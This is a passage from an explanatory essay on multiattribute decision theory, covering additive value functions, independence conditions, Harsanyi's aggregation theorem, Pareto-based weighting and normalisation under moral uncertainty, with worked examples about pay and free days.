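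If the dimensions are pay, free days and safety, the analyst checks that trade-offs between pay and free days do not depend on safety, and that trade-offs between free days and safety do not depend on pay. Because these two pairs share free days, independence also follows for each dimension alone and for the remaining pair, pay and safety. In general, *n* dimensions require checks on only *n* − 1 pairs, as Cordone (2024) notes in *Decision Methods and Models*.

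### The additive representation theorem

Suppose that an agent's ranking is complete and transitive, and that at least three dimensions matter to her, meaning that a change on that dimension alone sometimes makes an option better. The version of the theorem that Bouyssou and Pirlot give also assumes restricted solvability. If a job is at least as good as some option x when its salary is high, and at most as good as x when its salary is low, then some salary makes it exactly as good as x. The same must hold for every other dimension. Under these assumptions, a sum represents the ranking if and only if two conditions hold:

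- The dimensions are mutually preferentially independent.
- The ranking is Archimedean: a series of equally valuable steps up one dimension cannot go on for ever without passing any given level of that dimension.

Debreu's version assumes continuity and dimensions without gaps instead of solvability. The lexicographic ranking of jobs violates solvability because no salary makes a job with 10 free days exactly as good as one with a $12,000 salary and 20 free days.

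Restricted solvability can hold even when no gain on one attribute would make up for a loss on another. Bouyssou and Pirlot imagine a firm comparing a software project with an investment in the cocaine market. Perhaps no profit could make the cocaine investment as good as the software project. Restricted solvability allows this because it applies only when one level of profit is too low and another is high enough.

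The proof builds the value functions by using one dimension to measure another, as one measures a plank by laying copies of a short rod end to end. Suppose an analyst doesn't know that the person from the first section values a job at p + 4.33 · ln d. The analyst starts from a job with $12,000 and 10 free days and uses the raise from $12,000 to $13,000 as the unit.

1. How many free days would make a $12,000 job exactly as good as a $13,000 job with 10? She answers 12.6.
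2. How many would make a $12,000 job exactly as good as a $13,000 job with 12.6? She answers 15.9.
3. How many would make a $12,000 job exactly as good as a $13,000 job with 15.9? She answers 20.

The steps from 10 to 12.6, 12.6 to 15.9 and 15.9 to 20 free days are each worth the same raise to her, so 10, 12.6, 15.9 and 20 days score 0, 1, 2 and 3. The steps get longer because each extra day is worth less to her than the one before. A smaller raise gives a finer scale. The analyst can then measure pay in the same way, using a stretch of free days as the unit, and never asks how important free time is.

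By the theorem, the only arbitrary choices in this procedure are the starting level on each dimension and the size of the unit. If v₁, …, vₙ and w₁, …, wₙ both represent the ranking, then vᵢ = a·wᵢ + bᵢ for every dimension i, where a is positive and the same for all dimensions, while the constants bᵢ can differ. The analyst may add 50 points to every salary's score, since that raises every job's total equally. But doubling only the pay scores would turn p + 0.3d into 2p + 0.3d and cut the price of a free day from $300 to $150. Once the analyst has chosen which level of each dimension scores 0 and which scores 1, and has made the weights add up to 1, the preferences determine every weight.

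When there are only a few options, solvability usually fails and the numbers are less definite. For example, a person might rank combinations of three salaries and two holiday allowances in this order, from best to worst: high pay and long holidays, middle and long, high and short, low and long, middle and short, low and short. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 for the high, middle and low salaries, with 3 and 0.5 for the long and short holidays, reproduce this order. Salary scores of 3, 2 and 0 with the same holiday scores also reproduce it. The middle salary is a third of the way up the salary scale in the first case and two thirds of the way up in the second, and the ranking doesn't favour either position. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* examines when a finite set of comparisons determines the scores.

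### Why two dimensions need a further condition

With only two dimensions, preferential independence is easy to satisfy. It holds if more pay is better whatever the number of free days, and more free days are better whatever the pay. The person in the next table meets both conditions. She ranks nine jobs from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and the ranks rise along every row and column.

| Monthly pay | 10 days | 15 days | 20 days |
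|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $13,500 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| $15,000 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Yet no sum fits this table. She ranks $12,000 with 15 days above $13,500 with 10, so going from 10 to 15 days must add more than the raise from $12,000 to $13,500. She also ranks $13,500 with 20 days above $15,000 with 15, so going from 15 to 20 days must add more than the raise from $13,500 to $15,000. In a sum, going from 10 to 20 days would then add more than both raises together, so $12,000 with 20 days would have to rank above $15,000 with 10. But she ranks it just below, 4th from the bottom rather than 5th. Rescaling the ranks can't make a sum fit, because the argument uses only the order of the jobs.

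The condition that she violates is double cancellation. For any salaries p, q and r, and any numbers of free days a, b and c:

If (p, a) is at least as good as (q, b), and (q, c) is at least as good as (r, a), then (p, c) is at least as good as (r, b).

Any sum satisfies this condition, because adding the two inequalities puts the values of q and a on both sides, where they cancel. Replacing each comparison with "exactly as good as" gives the Thomsen condition. For two dimensions that both matter, a complete and transitive ranking with restricted solvability fits a sum if and only if it satisfies preferential independence, the Thomsen condition and the Archimedean condition. The table shows why solvability is needed here. Its ranking contains no ties, so it satisfies the Thomsen condition automatically.

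A third dimension makes the extra condition unnecessary, because it can serve as a measuring rod for the other two. Suppose that (p, a) is exactly as good as (q, b), and (q, c) is exactly as good as (r, a). Let the jobs also differ in safety, and suppose that some change of safety from s to t exactly offsets the change of salary from p to q. Mutual preferential independence then gives a chain of equally good jobs:

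- (p, c, s) is as good as (q, c, t), because the change of safety offsets the change of salary whatever the number of free days.
- (q, c, t) is as good as (r, a, t), by the second supposition, which holds at any level of safety.
- (r, a, t) is as good as (r, b, s). To see this, note that (q, a, t) is as good as (p, a, s), which by the first supposition is as good as (q, b, s). So going from a to b offsets going from t back to s, whatever the salary.

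Hence (p, c) is as good as (r, b) at the same level of safety, which is the Thomsen condition.

Without solvability, double cancellation may not be enough to guarantee that additive scores exist. Gonzales, in *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on Every Components*, constructs a 4 by 4 table that satisfies independence and the Thomsen condition, but in which three ties would, under additive scores, imply a fourth that does not hold. Further conditions of this type combine more and more comparisons, but Bouyssou and Pirlot report that no finite list of them is sufficient for every finite set of options. For any particular finite set, each comparison can be written as a linear inequality between unknown scores, and linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can determine whether any scores satisfy all the inequalities.

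### Products that are sums in disguise

Suppose someone ranks jobs by the product of pay and free days. Adding the logarithms of the two gives the same ranking, because ln(xy) = ln x + ln y and the logarithm of a positive number rises whenever the number does. The ranking can therefore be represented by a sum, even though pay and free days seem to interact in the product, where an extra day adds more when pay is high. According to Luce and Narens (1983), classical physics conventionally represents such structures by products, and the logarithmic form would work equally well.

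The quantities have to be positive. If a job with no free days scored zero at every salary, the person would be indifferent to pay in such jobs but not in others, which would violate preferential independence.

When a utility function is smooth, its trade-off rates can show whether it can be rewritten as a sum. Four jobs that combine two salaries with two numbers of free days form the corners of a rectangle. Cordone shows that a sum requires preferential independence and also that multiplying the rates at one pair of opposite corners gives the same result as multiplying the rates at the other pair. If utility is pay p times free days d, the price of a free day is p/d, which meets this condition on the rates.

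| Monthly pay | Price of a free day at 10 days | Price of a free day at 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $1,200 | $600 |
| $15,000 | $1,500 | $750 |

In thousands of dollars, 1.2 × 0.75 and 0.6 × 1.5 both equal 0.9, so these values pass the test. The function x + y + xy² also rises with x and y when both are positive, but it fails because, with x and y at 0 or 1, the two pairs of opposite corners give products of 1.5 and 0.5.

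Taking logarithms preserves the ranking but not the sizes of improvements, which can mislead an analyst. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, describe a person who values a life at q × √l × u(c), where q is quality of health, l is length in years and c is consumption. If an analyst asks her which level of health is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, she answers 0.6, because her value is proportional to q for a given length and consumption. In the sum of logarithms, the halfway point is √0.2, or about 0.45. If the analyst uses such answers to score each dimension and adds the scores, the total is a weighted sum of q, √l and u(c), which can rank lives in the wrong order.

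Adding up separately assessed scores also requires difference independence, which means that an improvement on one dimension counts as equally large whatever the levels of the others. That condition fails here, because better health is worth more to this person in a longer life. Some economists doubt that comparing the sizes of improvements means anything, since no choice reveals how they compare. Smith and Dyer consider using willingness to pay instead of such judgements. This works if the most a person would pay for each improvement does not depend on her salary or on the other dimensions. But that assumption is a form of difference independence, and it also makes value linear in money.

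### Sums under risk

When the options include lotteries, we can't replace a utility function with its logarithm, because a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function is unique apart from its zero and unit. Suppose pay and leisure can each score 1 or 2. One person has the utility function xy and another has ln x + ln y, so they rank all certain outcomes the same way. They can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives either 2 on both dimensions or 1 on both, and the second gives 2 on one dimension and 1 on the other, with the coin deciding which. The first person prefers the first toss, which has an expected utility of 2.5 against 2, while the second person is indifferent.

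Both tosses give an even chance of 1 or 2 on each dimension, so they differ only in how the levels are combined. Additive independence means indifference in all such cases, so that preferences over lotteries depend only on the chances of each level of each dimension. A utility function under risk is a sum if and only if additive independence holds. John Harsanyi's theorem, which the next section covers, derives a weighted sum under risk from a Pareto condition instead.

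Many people would violate additive independence because they want to avoid doing badly on everything at once. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* emphasizes a weaker condition, utility independence. A set of dimensions is utility independent of the rest if preferences over lotteries that vary only within the set do not depend on the fixed levels of the rest. Keeney notes that this implies preferential independence, because a sure option is a lottery with one possible outcome. The converse is false, since someone might always prefer more pay but take fewer risks with it when she has little free time.

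If every set of dimensions is utility independent of the rest, the utility function is either a weighted sum or has the multiplicative form

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

Here u and each single-dimension utility function uᵢ run from 0 at worst to 1 at best. The constant kᵢ is the utility of an option that is best on dimension i and worst on all the others. If the constant for pay, k₁, is 0.4, the person is indifferent between the best pay with the worst leisure for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of the best of both and a 60% chance of the worst of both.

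The k's determine K. At the best level of every dimension, u and all the uᵢ equal 1. With k₁ = 0.4 and k₂ = 0.3, this gives

1 + K = (1 + 0.4K)(1 + 0.3K) = 1 + 0.7K + 0.12K²

so 0.3K = 0.12K². The solution K = 0 corresponds to a weighted sum, but then the k's would have to add up to 1, and they add up to 0.7. So K = 0.3/0.12 = 2.5, and multiplying out gives

u = 0.4u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.3u₁u₂

The last term is a bonus for doing well on both dimensions. Panchal's *Multi-attribute Utility Theory* describes the dimensions as complements when K is positive and substitutes when K is negative. The next table compares two coin tosses for three people. The first toss gives either the best of both dimensions or the worst of both, while the second gives the best of one dimension and the worst of the other.

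| k₁ | k₂ | K | Expected utility: both best or both worst | Expected utility: one best, one worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.71 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

The first person gambles on getting both goods because each is worth more to her when she also has the other. The third prefers to be sure of getting one because either good alone mostly satisfies her.

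An example in Keeney and Raiffa's book, about a fire department's response times, involves substitutes. To test utility independence, the analyst asks which guaranteed arrival time for the first ladder truck would be as good as an even chance of 1 or 5 minutes, if the second truck arrives after 6 minutes. The analyst then asks the same question with the second truck arriving after 8 minutes. If the answer stays the same, utility independence passes this test. In the utility function that Panchal reproduces, the later the first truck arrives, the more it matters that the second comes soon after. A weighted sum of the two trucks' utilities would give the second truck's arrival time the same importance no matter when the first arrived.

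When all outcomes are certain, the multiplicative form can be converted to a sum. In the first example, the logarithm of 1 + Ku is ln(1 + u₁) + ln(1 + 0.75u₂), which ranks certain options exactly as u does. Preferences can therefore satisfy every condition for a weighted sum under certainty and still fail additive independence under risk.

### Testing the conditions, and what analysts do when they fail

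There seems to be no reliable general estimate of how often people's judgements satisfy these conditions, partly because exact indifference is hard to judge. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that experiments suggest assessing additive value functions is difficult and subject to several cognitive biases, and an error in an early answer carries over into later ones. A violation may therefore come from noise rather than a real interaction between dimensions.

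Passing a small test doesn't show much either. The numbers 1 to 9 can fill a 3 by 3 table in 42 ways if every row and column must increase, and only 6 of these violate double cancellation. So someone who always preferred more to less but otherwise answered at random, with each table equally likely, would pass six times in seven.

Most analysts appear to assume that the conditions hold, so the popularity of weighted sums is poor evidence that people's preferences are additive. One study that Smith and Dyer discuss used a weighted sum over 134 dimensions to compare 43 concepts for air and space systems, and described its approach only as standard decision analysis. Smith and Dyer know of only one application of the full method for finding halfway points through trade-offs with a second dimension, and they doubt that even the subjects in that case paid attention to the trade-offs. They advise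 analysts to ask whether the trade-offs between two dimensions, or the size of an improvement, depend on the other dimensions.

When a check fails, the usual advice is to redefine the dimensions. Bouyssou and colleagues cite several authors who hold that such failures almost always come from poorly structured dimensions. For example, the person who values a job at p + 0.1·d·h violates independence when the dimensions are pay, days and surroundings. If d × h becomes a single dimension, "quality of free time", her value is a plain sum.

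This advice is useful but hard to refute, since an analyst can always merge dimensions until none interact. Merging wine and dish into "the meal" removes the violation, but the diner must then judge every combination separately. Adding a third dimension for how well the wine suits the dish violates the theorem's assumption that every combination of levels is a possible option, because red wine with fish cannot have the suitability of white wine with fish.

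Analysts can instead add interaction terms. If each single dimension is utility independent of the rest, the utility function is a sum of the uᵢ and their products, with a separate coefficient for every combination of dimensions. Five dimensions then need 31 coefficients, where a weighted sum needs 5. As a compromise, the multiplicative form derives all the interactions from the five k's, but it requires them to follow a single pattern governed by K. A third approach keeps the sum and treats the violations as errors. The analyst looks for the scores that contradict the fewest of the person's judgements, or asks the person to reconsider some of those judgements.

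For a small number of options, an analyst can do without an overall formula. In the method of even swaps, which Bouyssou and Pirlot illustrate with a consultant choosing an office, the person changes an option on two dimensions so that it stays as good as before. The consultant would pay $250 more a month to add 250 square feet to one office. The adjusted office is as large as a rival that costs $150 a month less than the adjusted rent, has more clients nearby and is equal in every other respect, so the rival is better. Each swap concerns a particular office, so it doesn't matter whether the consultant would trade rent for space at a different rate if the office had a different size or rent. But the method gives only a choice from the current list, and if another office comes up for rent, the consultant must answer more questions.

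## What fixes the weights: Pareto arguments and normalisation

The tests in the previous section start from an agent's ranking of whole options and check whether a sum fits it. One can also start from her separate values. Suppose she cares about her work and her family, and each concern on its own ranks every option and every lottery. Two theorems show that if she follows her values wherever they agree, she acts as if she were maximising a weighted sum, but neither theorem determines the weights.

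### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was concerned with a society and its members. His theorem also covers a single agent if her values take the place of the members. It makes three assumptions:

- Each value ranks lotteries in a way that satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so value i has a utility function uᵢ.
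- The agent's overall ranking also satisfies the axioms, so it has a utility function u.
- Pareto indifference: if two lotteries are equally good by every one of her values, she is indifferent between them.

It follows that u = c₀ + c₁u₁ + … + cₘuₘ for some constants c₀, …, cₘ.

*Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives a short proof for a finite number of outcomes. Each utility function is then a list of numbers, one for each outcome. If the list for u were not a weighted sum of the lists for the uᵢ plus a constant, some small shift of probability between outcomes would change the expected value of u but not that of any uᵢ. The agent would then prefer one of two lotteries that are equally good by all her values, which contradicts Pareto indifference.

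Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. An agent with the utility function −(u₁ + u₂) satisfies it, although she takes the worse option whenever her values agree. To guarantee that no weight is negative, we need a slightly stronger condition: if one lottery is at least as good as another by all her values, she must find it at least as good overall.

The second assumption is open to doubt because real people violate the expected utility axioms. *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects* (Mongin and Pivato, 2015) replaces expected utility with weaker conditions. Roughly, a prospect must rank higher if it is better by one value and the same by the others, or if it has a better result in one state of the world and the same result in every other state. Her ranking of results must not depend on which state occurs. Together with some technical conditions, these imply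 both the weighted sum and expected utility. The argument therefore works with weaker assumptions than Harsanyi's, but anyone who rejects expected utility must also reject at least one of them.

Hänni has doubts about applying the theorem within one person. Duty-based ethics may not yield a ranking of lotteries at all. A whole person may also have preferences that she does not hold on behalf of any part of herself, such as a wish for balance between work and family.

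### Pareto-optimal policies

Harsanyi's theorem applies to an agent who already has a consistent overall ranking, so it does not help someone who is torn between her values and has no such ranking. *A fungibility theorem* (Stiennon, 2013) addresses her case with a result credited to an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong.

A policy is a plan for what to do after every possible sequence of observations. For each policy, let v₁, …, vₙ be the expected amounts of the things the agent values. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy is a Pareto improvement on it. The theorem requires the set of available policies to be convex, meaning that for any two policies and any probability p, some available policy has expected amounts equal to p times the first policy's plus 1 − p times the second's. This holds if the agent can toss a biased coin at the start, then follow the first policy with probability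 p and the second otherwise.

The theorem states that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ for some non-negative weights. At least one weight has to be positive, because every policy maximises a sum whose weights are all zero. With two values, the proof runs as follows:

1. Plot each policy as a point (v₁, v₂). By convexity, the plotted region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.
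2. Take a Pareto-optimal point x and draw the quadrant of all points that are higher than x on both values. No plotted point lies in this quadrant, because it would be a Pareto improvement on x.
3. The region and the quadrant are convex and do not overlap, so a straight line separates them. The line passes through x, which belongs to the region and is the corner of the quadrant.
4. Along this line, some weighted sum c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ is constant. Choose the signs so that the sum is higher on the quadrant's side. All the policies are on the other side or on the line, so none has a higher sum than x.
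5. Neither weight is negative. If c₁ were, moving far enough to the right within the quadrant would bring the sum below its value at x, and so to the wrong side of the line.

With more than two values, a hyperplane replaces the line. Stiennon's *Proof of fungibility theorem* notes that the argument covers only a finite list of values, and that a Pareto-optimal policy may not exist, although one does if the plotted region is closed and bounded.

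The Pareto argument requires the set of achievable value vectors to be convex. Suppose an agent cannot randomise and has only three policies, with values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The third is Pareto-optimal, but it does not maximise any weighted sum of the two values. If the weights add up to 1, it always scores 0.4, while one of the other policies scores at least 0.5.

Stiennon concludes that a person whose present policy is not Pareto-optimal can adopt a suitable weighted sum and expect more of some things she values without expecting less of any. The ratio of two weights is then the rate at which she trades one value for the other, such as the number of dollars that an hour of her time is worth.

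### Weights that depend on the options and on beliefs

In the discussion of *A fungibility theorem*, Wei Dai objected that a rule can choose a Pareto-optimal policy every time without maximising one fixed weighted sum, because different feasible sets may require different weights.

His example was the Nash bargaining solution, a rule for two parties who can gain from an agreement. It selects the point with the highest product of gains, measured from the disagreement point, which is what the parties get if they fail to agree. Suppose a person applies this rule to the value she gets from work, v₁, and from family, v₂, with the disagreement point at zero. Her best available combinations lie on the curve v₁² + v₂² = 1, where neither value is negative. The product v₁v₂ is highest at about (0.71, 0.71). The curve has a slope of −1 there, so the same point maximises v₁ + v₂, and her implied weights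 are 1:1.

Now suppose better opportunities at work double the v₁ of every policy. The curve becomes (v₁/2)² + v₂² = 1, and the product is highest at about (1.41, 0.71). At that point, gaining one more unit of v₁ means giving up half a unit of v₂, so the implied weights on work and family are 1:2. An agent with fixed weights of 1:1 would have moved to about (1.79, 0.45).

The ratio would also become 1:2 if v₁ were merely measured in units half as large. Keeping the same policy would then make sense, because only the scale would have changed. But the Nash solution does not depend on units, so it also keeps the same policy when each policy really does bring twice as much success at work.

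Stiennon replied that a person with beliefs about which feasible sets she will face can choose her decision rule in advance. That is a single choice from a single convex set, so the theorem gives one set of weights for all her later choices. The next table shows an example in which she considers the original and stretched curves equally likely.

| Rule | Original curve | Stretched curve | Expected result |
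|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution, applied to each curve separately | (0.71, 0.71) | (1.41, 0.71) | (1.06, 0.71) |
| Fixed weights of 2:3 | (0.55, 0.83) | (1.60, 0.60) | (1.08, 0.72) |

The fixed weights give her more of both. She puts her family first when opportunities at work are ordinary and her work first when they are good. So the reply is right that she loses by bargaining afresh each time. She can still use the Nash solution if she applies it once to the expected results of whole policies, which here gives weights of almost exactly 2:3.

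But the ratio of 2:3 depends on the equal probabilities, so the weights reflect her expectations about the world as well as what she values. If she were nearly certain of the original curve, bargaining over policies would give weights close to 1:1, and if she were nearly certain of the stretched one, they would be close to 1:2. Wei Dai made this point in general terms, and Stiennon added a note accepting it. A policy that looks like a Pareto improvement under today's beliefs may not have looked like one under yesterday's, and it is unclear which beliefs the person should use.

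Wei Dai also argued that such weights can be redundant. The person obtains them by finding an acceptable point on the curve and working backwards from its slope, but by then she has already made the choice. The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but the two agreed that an agent whose policy maximises a weighted sum need not calculate that sum to decide what to do.

An observer can still work backwards from the outcome alone to recover how much each party counts, as Diffractor describes in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*. If the possible outcomes form a smooth curve, the chosen outcome determines the ratio of the weights exactly, except at an end point such as (1, 0), where the weight on family comes out as zero even if the person cares about her family. With a short list of options, the observer may learn very little. In an example from Vaniver, another participant in the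 discussion, two people buy one lottery ticket together. Ticket B is worth 0.66 to Vaniver and 1.24 to the partner, while ticket C is worth 0.64 and 1.86. If they choose C, the observer learns only that Vaniver's weight is less than 31 times the partner's.

The same example shows how much the disagreement point matters. If staying out of the deal is worth 0.635 to Vaniver and 1 to the partner, their gains are 0.025 and 0.24 from B, and 0.005 and 0.86 from C. B beats C because it has the higher product, which happens because Vaniver would lose so little by refusing the deal. People who bargain often have such a fallback, but it is hard to say what it would mean for one of a person's own values to reject a deal. If the disagreement point is arbitrary, the weights that follow from it are arbitrary too.

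### When more of every value is worse

Both theorems assume that a person should welcome a higher expected amount of everything she values. Another commenter challenged this with a choice between 100 units each of food and water and 1,000 units of just one of them, chosen at random. The random option gives her an expected 500 units of each, but she would die within about a day, whereas the first option would keep her alive for about 100 days.

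The clearest example is when utility is the product v₁v₂. A fair coin flip between (2, 0) and (0, 2) has an expected value of 1 on each dimension, so it is a Pareto improvement in expected values over a sure (0.9, 0.9). But the flip always gives a utility of 0, while the sure option gives 0.81.

Stiennon answered that the theorem does not apply to such values. It covers only values that the person would want to maximise in expectation whenever the expected amounts of the others are fixed. The product fails this test because a sure (0.9, 1) is better than the flip, even though both have an expected v₂ of 1 and the flip has a higher expected v₁. The commenter accepted this and asked whether the things people normally list as their values, such as their own happiness and everyone's total happiness, pass the test. The reply was that they probably do not.

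That is a serious limitation. Food and water both serve survival, so an analyst can put survival on the list in their place. But work and family may also be worth more together than apart, and there is no obvious single good that both serve. Harsanyi's theorem has the same limitation, because when each value depends on its own dimension, the theorem's Pareto condition implies the additive independence of the previous section, which a product of values violates.

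Fairness causes a different problem. Someone with one sweet and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the sweet to either child outright, so she partly values the lottery itself. She could treat "Alice gets it after a fair toss" and "Alice gets it" as separate outcomes. But the proof of convexity assumes that randomising between two policies gives exactly the average of their values, which is false if the toss has a value of its own.

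When the Pareto condition fails only slightly, a weighted sum still closely approximates the agent's utility. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, assumes that if lottery x is at least as good as lottery y by every value, the agent's utility for x is lower than her utility for y by at most ε. This condition holds if and only if some non-negative weighted sum of the values, plus a constant, is within ε/2 of her utility at every option. The bound is ε/2 because the weighted sum's error varies by at most ε in total, and the constant can be chosen to centre that error on zero.

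Consider the bound for the product v₁v₂, with both values running from 0 to 1. The worst violation has size ½. A coin flip between (1, 1) and (0, 0) has an expected utility of ½, and one between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has an expected utility of 0, although both flips have the same expected v₁ and the same expected v₂. The bound is therefore ¼. The sum ½v₁ + ½v₂ − ¼ achieves it, because it differs from the product by (v₁ − ½)(v₂ − ½), which is at most ¼ in size. Nascimento proves that, under continuity conditions this example meets, the smallest possible error is exactly half the largest violation, so no other weights do better.

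An error of a quarter of the scale is large, so the result is reassuring only when values interact weakly. Doubling the agent's overall utility also doubles ε, but rescaling the separate values doesn't change ε because the weights adjust.

### Range and variance normalisation

In Harsanyi's theorem, the weights follow from an overall ranking that the agent already has. In the fungibility theorem, every ratio of weights selects some point on the curve between work and family, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing one ratio over another. A person without a settled ranking therefore has to get the weights from another source.

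Philosophers have studied this problem mostly as one of moral uncertainty, where a person has to act without knowing which moral theory is true. In an example from Riedener's *Uncertain Values* (2021), Raphael has one pill, which can relieve either Martha's mild headache or a donkey's much greater pain, and he is unsure whether human interests count for more than those of animals. Riedener defends maximising expected value, which weights each theory's valuation by the probability that the theory is true. Besides these probabilities, Raphael has to know how large the difference in value between the two acts is on one theory compared with the other. Many philosophers doubt that such comparisons are meaningful, for the same reason that a utility function has no natural unit.

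Normalisation avoids the question by rescaling every utility function according to a fixed rule and then adding them. Range normalisation rescales each function so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. Variance normalisation divides each function by its standard deviation, which measures how widely its scores spread around their mean. Calculating the standard deviation requires a probability for each option. A third rule, which Armstrong describes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, sets the mean to 0 and the maximum to 1.

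Suppose a person finds theories A and B equally probable and has four options, which she treats as equally likely when calculating means and variances. A gives them utilities of 1, 0.05, 0 and 0, and B gives them 0, 1, 1 and 0. These utilities leave out additive constants, which do not affect the choice.

| Rule | Multiplier for A | Multiplier for B | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
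| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Variance | 2.35 | 2 | 2.35 | 2.12 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean 0, maximum 1 | 1.36 | 2 | 1.36 | 2.07 | 2 | 0 |

Range normalisation selects option 2, because both theories run from 0 to 1 and the 0.05 that A gives option 2 breaks its tie with option 1. Variance normalisation selects option 1, because it gives A the larger multiplier. B rates half the options good and half bad, so its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. A's scores are nearly the same for three of the four options, so their standard deviation is only 0.43.

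*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that variance normalisation is the most plausible way to give every theory an "equal say". Range normalisation uses only a theory's best and worst options, so a theory that places every option at one extreme or the other has more influence than one that mostly uses the middle of its scale. Variance normalisation corrects for this by taking all the options into account. Equal say is an attractive aim for someone who cannot compare the theories' units, but if the choice really is trivial under one theory and momentous under the other, normalisation removes that difference.

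The multipliers also depend on which options the person includes. Removing option 4 should not matter, because both theories rank it last or joint last. But without it, the standard deviations become 0.46 for A and 0.47 for B, and option 2 now beats option 1 by 2.23 to 2.17. Range normalisation can also reverse the ranking. Suppose we add to the original four a fifth option that nobody would choose, which scores 0 on A and −1 on B. B's range doubles, its multiplier falls to ½, and option 1 now beats option 2 by 1 to 0.55.

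According to Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every normalisation that leads to Pareto-optimal choices either lets one theory dictate the result or is sensitive to irrelevant options. He counts the Nash solution as one of these normalisations because it also amounts to a choice of scales. Armstrong worked on the question with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, and reports that the search for a principled rule failed in a certain sense.

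Someone who renormalises before each choice can do badly by every theory she considers possible. Gustafsson proves this in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* for variance normalisation and several other methods that avoid comparing theories. The four options above illustrate this. On Monday she faces all four, but B's stakes are ten times higher, so B scores them 0, 10, 10 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of ten, and she takes option 1. On Tuesday she faces only the first three. B's scores are back to their original values, but A's stakes are ten times higher, so A scores the options 10, 0.5 and 0. She normalises again and takes option 2.

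| Choices | Total according to A | Total according to B |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 on Monday, option 2 on Tuesday | 1.5 | 1 |
| Option 2 on Monday, option 1 on Tuesday | 10.05 | 10 |

Both theories strongly favour the opposite choices. Each theory's own comparison of Monday with Tuesday was enough to show this, without comparing A with B, but she discarded that information by normalising each day separately. Developers who rescale reward signals while training an AI system face a related difficulty, which a later section covers.

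She could avoid the loss by normalising once, over policies for both days. But the scales would then depend on the options she expected when she set them. If she later learned that option 4 had never been available, she would have to either keep scales based on a mistake or renormalise. Renormalising could reverse a choice that neither theory gave her reason to reconsider.

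## How weights depend on the range of options and on the question asked

When an analyst scores each dimension from 0 for the worst available level to 1 for the best, a dimension's weight measures the value of moving from worst to best, so it depends on which options are available. This isn't a problem if the analyst already knows the decision maker's trade-off rates and calculates the weights from them. Usually, though, the analyst has to ask the decision maker for the weights, and in most experiments people's answers change much less with the range than they should.

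### The range rule

Suppose a person always values a free day at $300 a month, and the jobs on offer have between 0 and 30 free days. Going from 0 to 30 days is worth $9,000 a month to her. If pay ranges from $10,000 to $20,000, the full rise in pay is worth $10,000, so her weights are about 0.53 on pay and 0.47 on days. If pay ranges only from $12,000 to $15,000, the full rise is worth $3,000, and her weights are 0.25 and 0.75. A free day is worth $300 in both cases, so the weights change only because pay is scaled to a different range.

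Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, derive the general rule:

new weight on dimension i = Tᵢwᵢ / (T₁w₁ + … + Tₙwₙ)

Here wᵢ is the old weight and Tᵢ is the value of the new range divided by the value of the old one. In the example, T is 0.3 for pay and 1 for days. Multiplying pay's old weight of 0.53 by 0.3 gives 0.16, so its new weight is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.47), or 0.25.

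T is the ratio of the two ranges' values, which need not equal the ratio of their lengths. Take the person from earlier sections whose value for d free days is 4.33 · ln d. If the days on offer run from 10 to 20 instead of from 5 to 20, the range is only a third shorter, but T is ½, because going from 5 to 10 days matters as much to her as going from 10 to 20.

If an analyst kept the weights of 0.53 and 0.47 after the pay range narrowed, 30 free days would count for slightly less than a $3,000 raise, and one day would be worth $90. The job with $15,000 and 10 days would score 0.68 and the job with $12,000 and 20 days would score 0.32, although she finds them equally good.

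### Three ways to ask for weights

The simplest method is direct importance rating. The analyst asks the person to rate the importance of pay and free time, then divides each rating by their total. In one version, the Simple Multiattribute Rating Technique (SMART), the least important dimension gets 10 points and the person scores the others relative to it. If she gives free time 10 and pay 20, the weights are 0.33 and 0.67. These weights imply that a free day is worth $167 when pay runs from $10,000 to $20,000, but only $50 when it runs from $12,000 to $15,000. The analyst can't tell from her ratings which range she had in mind, if any. Later versions of SMART specify the ranges.

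Swing weighting asks about specific improvements. With pay running from $12,000 to $15,000, it works as follows:

1. The analyst describes a job that is worst on everything, with $12,000 and no free days.
2. The person chooses which dimension she would first move to its best level. She chooses free days, and that move gets 100 points.
3. She says how much the raise to $15,000 is worth by comparison. It is worth a third as much to her, so it gets 33 points.
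4. Dividing by the total of 133 gives weights of 0.25 on pay and 0.75 on days.

The trade-off procedure, which Keeney and Raiffa set out in 1976, avoids points and ratios altogether:

1. The person compares a job with $15,000 and no free days with one that has $12,000 and 30 free days. She prefers the one with 30 days.
2. The analyst asks how many free days would make the $12,000 job exactly as good as the $15,000 job with none. She answers 10.
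3. Ten days are a third of the way up the scale for days, so the weight on pay is a third of the weight on days. Since the two add up to 1, they are again 0.25 and 0.75.

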